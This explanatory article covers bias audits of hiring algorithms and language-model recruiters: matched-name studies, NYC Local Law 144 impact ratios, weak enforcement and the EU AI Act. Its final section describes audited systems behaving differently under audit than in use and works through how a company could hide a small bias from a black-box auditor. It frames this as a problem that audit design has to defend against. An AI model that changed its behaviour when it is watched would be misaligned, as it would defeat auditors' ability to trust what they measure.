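In the best-known matched-application study, published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent invented CVs to employers in Boston and Chicago. Applicants with names typical of white Americans got callbacks about 9.7% of the time, compared with 6.5% for names typical of Black Americans. Kline, Rose and Walters published a much larger test in 2022, based on about 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 companies. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) reports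 that distinctively Black names reduced the employer contact rate in that test by 2.1 percentage points. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) gives a gap of 1.6 points for applications to similar jobs at the same company.

### Language models as recruiters

Gao and colleagues ran this kind of test on 14 language models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They took 6,006 real US adverts for entry-level jobs and invented four pairs of applicants for each. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, and differed only in name. Each model played a hiring manager and answered "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview, considering one applicant at a time. The researchers then repeated the test with male and female names.

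| Model | White minus Black interview rate (percentage points) | Male minus female interview rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | no clear gap | −5.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 mini (2026) | −0.14 | +0.11 |

The gaps below 0.4 points in this table could be due to chance, given how many models the researchers tested. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured white and male applicants, and no later model significantly favoured either. Llama 3.1 8B had the largest racial gap in the study, 3.01 points in favour of Black applicants. Gao and colleagues suggest that the training companies use to make models behave acceptably caused the reversal. They didn't test this explanation, and only one of their models dates from before 2024.

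Keita and colleagues tested how models estimate salaries. They gave each of 2,484 anonymised CVs 12 identities, one for each combination of two sexes and six ethnic groups. Five models estimated a salary for every version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior HR expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the male versions got higher estimates on average, by between 1% and 2.8%. Both studies tested DeepSeek and Llama models, though perhaps not the same versions. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 3.3 70B favoured women for interviews, while the models from these families in the salary test favoured men. An auditor who checked only one of these decisions could therefore get the direction of the bias wrong for the other.

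Some of the salary gap came from wording. The male versions described applicants with words such as "technical" and the female versions with words such as "understanding", because people often describe men and women this way. In a smaller test with 300 CVs, the researchers kept these descriptions the same and varied only the name, title and pronouns. The male details still raised the salary estimate in three of four models for the ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four for the senior expert. Where the effect was detectable, it accounted for a third to three-fifths of the original gap.

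Some tests find no statistically significant bias. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a study by Vohra and Ravikiran of hiring, lending and medical triage, in which applications differed only by name. None of the study's 36 preregistered comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple testing. The choice between asking for a rating and asking for a ranking affected the results about as much as the applicant's apparent identity did.

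### When the gap is a value weight

A matched test estimates the average effect of the changed attribute on decisions about the applications in the test. The listed qualifications are the same, so they can't explain a gap in decisions between groups. But a model might reject more applicants from one group because it predicts that they will do the job less well. Names can also suggest a person's education, income or citizenship.

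A gap between matched applications reflects a value weight only if the attribute that differs between them adds no information about performance to the rest of the application, or if the auditor can estimate that information and adjust for it. Auditors testing a language model also need to run identical applications repeatedly to account for random variation.

Even then, the size of the gap depends on how many applicants score near the cutoff, as well as on the weight. Suppose a tool scores applicants out of 100, deducts 2 points from one group and offers an interview to anyone with at least 60. The deduction changes the outcome only for people who would otherwise have scored between 60 and 62. If 20% of applicants are in that range, the matched test shows a gap of 20 percentage points, but the same deduction produces a gap of only 1 point if 1% are. In Gao and colleagues' test, GPT-3.5 Turbo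 gave the two applicants different answers in only 5.8% of pairs.

An auditor can measure the weight by varying a second attribute, such as experience, until both applicants do equally well. If applicants from one group need two extra years of experience to get the same response, the tool in effect deducts two years from everyone in that group.

### What Local Law 144 requires

Audits under New York City's Local Law 144 rely on statistics about real rather than invented applicants. The city enacted the law in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), it was the first law in the world to require companies to commission and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms.

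The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to assess people for a job or a promotion, if the software "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that the city's rules define that phrase narrowly. Software meets the definition only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. An employer that gives the score and the interview equal weight can therefore conclude that the law doesn't apply. Software that searches CV databases for people to invite to apply is also exempt, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the official guidance from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection.

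An independent auditor must examine the tool every year. Auditors can't work for the employer or the software vendor, have a financial interest in either, or have helped develop or use the tool. They don't need the city's approval. The employer, not the vendor, is responsible for making sure the audit happens.

The auditor's main task is to calculate an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two:

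**impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the group with the highest rate**

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) gives the example of a tool that selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The ratio for women is their selection rate divided by the men's, or 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. If a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median.

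Employers must publish these ratios with the selection or scoring rates, the number of applicants in each group, the number whose group is unknown, the source of the data, the date of the audit and the date they began using the tool. They must also give applicants who live in the city ten business days' notice before using the tool. The law sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require an employer to do anything about a low one, though discrimination laws still apply. Federal agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but this "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb and not the legal standard.

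### Two rules with the same ratio

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job. One tool selects everyone who passed a skills test, and another selects everyone without a career break.

| Applicants | Men | Women | Skills rule | Career-break rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the test, no career break | 30 | 20 | selects | selects |
| Passed the test, career break | 20 | 20 | selects | rejects |
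| Failed the test, no career break | 20 | 20 | rejects | selects |
| Failed the test, career break | 30 | 40 | rejects | rejects |

Both rules select 50 men and 40 women, so their published figures would be identical, with an impact ratio of 0.8 for women. But the skills rule ignores career breaks, while the career-break rule rejects anyone who has taken one, however skilled, including people who stopped work because of illness or to look after a child. It rejects 40 people who passed the test and takes 40 who failed it. The required calculations also leave out disability and age, although a meta-analysis cited by Keita and colleagues found that human employers discriminate against disabled and older applicants at least as severely as against ethnic minorities.

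A third tool could get the same ratio through direct discrimination. If 50 men and 50 women passed the test, and the tool rejected ten of those women because they were women, it would also select 50 men and 40 women. A matched test would detect this, because changing the name would change the result for some applicants. It would find no sex bias in the first two tools. The impact ratio is the same for all three because it depends on who is in each group as well as on how the tool treats them, as do the hit rates distorted by infra-marginality.

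The four-fifths rule also treats high and low selection rates differently. Fred Oswald of Rice University raised this in a comment on DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2022), a draft of the city's rules. He pointed out that selecting 1.5% of one group and 2% of another breaks the rule with a gap of half a percentage point, while selecting 76% and 95% satisfies it with a gap of 19 points. Liz O'Sullivan, whose company Parity audits such tools, warned that a tool could discriminate in engineering jobs and still get a good ratio if an auditor combined the results with those for nursing jobs.

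For tools that give scores, the ratio may have little to do with who gets a job. If half the men and half the women score above the median, the ratio is 1, even if the employer interviews only the top 5% and all of them are men.

### What employers published

Employers decide for themselves whether New York City's audit law covers their software, so an employer without a published audit may be breaking the law or may have decided that it doesn't apply. *Null Compliance* gets its title from this ambiguity. According to Gerchick and colleagues' summary of the study, it found only 13 different audit reports, which contained 386 impact ratios, 96% of them above 0.8.

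Gerchick and colleagues searched for over a year and found 44 reports, containing 116 audits, from July 2023 to early November 2024. The reports covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry survey found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. Not all such software falls under the law, so the compliance rate is unknown. The researchers found 2024 updates for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

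Of the 116 audits, 53% included at least one ratio below 0.8. All of these low ratios involved race, alone or combined with sex. Auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison, so 54% of audits included at least one ratio above 1, even though the definition rules this out.

Missing data is a more serious problem. In 83% of audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and in several audits these applicants far outnumbered the rest. The city doesn't allow auditors to infer the missing details. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the highest and lowest possible selection rates for each group. If a tool selected s of the n applicants known to belong to a group, and x applicants are unknown, then

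**s / (n + x) ≤ true selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (n + x)**

If 40 of 100 women and 50% of men are selected, and another 100 applicants are of unknown sex, the women's selection rate could be anywhere from 20% to 70%, and their impact ratio from 0.4 to 1.4. Across the published audits, 70% of ratios could have been below 0.8. That share is a worst case, because it assumes that every unknown applicant belongs to the group in question. If the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the share would be 28%.

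Some audits didn't use data from real applicants. The law allows "test data" if there is too little real data, and 16% of reports used it. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Another report's test data gave every group the same selection rate. Neither audit shows anything about how the tool treats people, yet both kinds can meet the legal requirement.

### Enforcement up to 2026

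The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective" in a report published in December 2025. DLA Piper reports that the department relied on complaints, but that 75% of the test calls the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline about hiring software never reached the department. It also reports that the department checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published in 2025.

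The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations and promised to ask employers for interviews and demonstrations where appropriate. It can seek penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (November 2026), the law firm WilmerHale told companies to expect tougher enforcement under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who has a larger budget and a new research and analytics division. The firm advised them to list all the automated hiring tools they use.

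Better enforcement would produce more audits, but they would still contain the same ratios. Other laws address discrimination more directly. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice when they use AI for these decisions, according to Cunningham and Witt (2026). In June 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, a large supplier of screening software, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black, female and older applicants. Such a lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal documents, which Local Law 144 doesn't require.

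### The European approach

The European Union's AI Act classifies AI used in recruitment as "high risk". Providers of such systems must manage risks, check their training data for possible biases, allow for human oversight and monitor the system after release. They must also keep technical documentation, which under Annex IV should cover the main design choices and what the system optimises for. This documentation comes much closer to a written record of value weights than an impact ratio does. A provider that honestly documented the career-break rule would have to explain why it chose that rule.

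However, outsiders may never see that explanation. Providers of hiring software generally assess their own compliance, without an independent auditor. The full documentation goes to regulators on request, not to the public. New York City requires an outside auditor and published results, but only for a narrow set of numbers.

These duties were to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for hiring and other listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The National Law Review reported the amendment in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

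### What inside access adds

An auditor with black-box access could find the career-break rule by submitting CVs with and without a break, but only if they thought to test for it. An auditor who could read the list of input variables would see it immediately. In Allegheny County, auditors with inside access went further and retrained the model to find out which design choices affected families and which affected accuracy.

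Inside access also helps when human decisions obscure what the software does. O'Sullivan noted that a hiring manager who is keen on diversity can offset a discriminatory algorithm, and that a biased manager can make unfair hires even when the algorithm is fair. In both cases, statistics on who got the job would mislead an auditor about the algorithm. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that Local Law 144 doesn't specify whether the audit should cover the tool alone, the whole hiring process or part of it.

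For language models, Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue that access to the model's internal workings lets auditors find inputs that cause failures more efficiently, and that retraining a model can expose behaviour that ordinary questions miss. Information about how the model was developed also helps auditors decide what to test. Much of their evidence concerns harmful outputs, not hiring, so it supports inside access in general but gives weaker support for any estimate of how many more biased hiring tools such access would uncover.

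Developers have reasons to limit access. A scoring formula may be a trade secret, and auditors often work for competing vendors. Training data may include real people's CVs. Anyone who copied a model could benefit from years of the developer's investment, and applicants who knew the formula could write their CVs to suit it. Privacy is especially difficult in hiring because auditors need to know applicants' race and sex. O'Sullivan said that vendors deliberately collect little of this information, partly to comply with privacy laws and partly because a leak could expose them to penalties. That caution partly explains the gaps in New York's published audits.

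Most of these arguments are stronger against publication than against inspection by an auditor bound by confidentiality. Casper and colleagues propose technical, physical and legal safeguards. For example, a vendor could let auditors examine a model on the vendor's premises without taking a copy. Under the AI Act, regulators can demand source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other tests and documents have proved insufficient. That is a reasonable compromise for code, but it would be a poor one for the list of input variables or the target variable. Disclosing those does vendors less harm and often reveals more about a system's value weights.

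### When the audited company doesn't cooperate

A company that expects an audit has a reason to look better than it is, and its system may behave differently under audit than in use. More access doesn't solve this if the company controls what the auditor sees. Under Local Law 144, employers can report selectively by restricting the period or region the data cover, as long as they disclose the restriction. According to Gerchick and colleagues, auditors interviewed in earlier research worried that some employers would exploit such flexibility.

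*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) finds that knowing something about the right answers in advance can help an auditor make a black-box audit more robust against this, but only under certain conditions.

An auditor who already knows applicants' skills can limit how much bias a company hides, but the company can still hide a small amount. Suppose an auditor has independently tested the skills of 100 men and 100 women, and a hiring tool normally selects 50 of the men and 30 of the women. To make the rates look equal in the audit, the company would have to change at least 20 of the tool's 200 answers. If the tool usually agrees with the skills tests 95% of the time, those changes could reduce agreement to 85%, which would give the auditor grounds to investigate. But a gap of two applicants could disappear with two changed answers, which the auditor couldn't distinguish from ordinary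 mistakes.

The auditor also has to decide how large a discrepancy should count as suspicious. The paper offers a method for setting this threshold to maximise the chance of catching dishonest companies. With a lower threshold, the auditor would also accuse more honest companies, so the choice of threshold reflects how serious the auditor considers a false accusation relative to a missed manipulation.

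The auditor's data must also be independent, because a company that already has the same data knows which of its answers the auditor can check. The paper recommends further work on audits that continue over time or adapt to earlier results, since passing one scheduled test is weak evidence of how a system behaves during the rest of the year.

The original matched-application studies avoided much of this problem because the employers didn't know anyone was testing them. An auditor could test hiring software the same way, by sending invented applications through an employer's ordinary website. But recruiters would spend time on people who don't exist, and the auditor would see only the final response, which may combine the software's score with a manager's decision.
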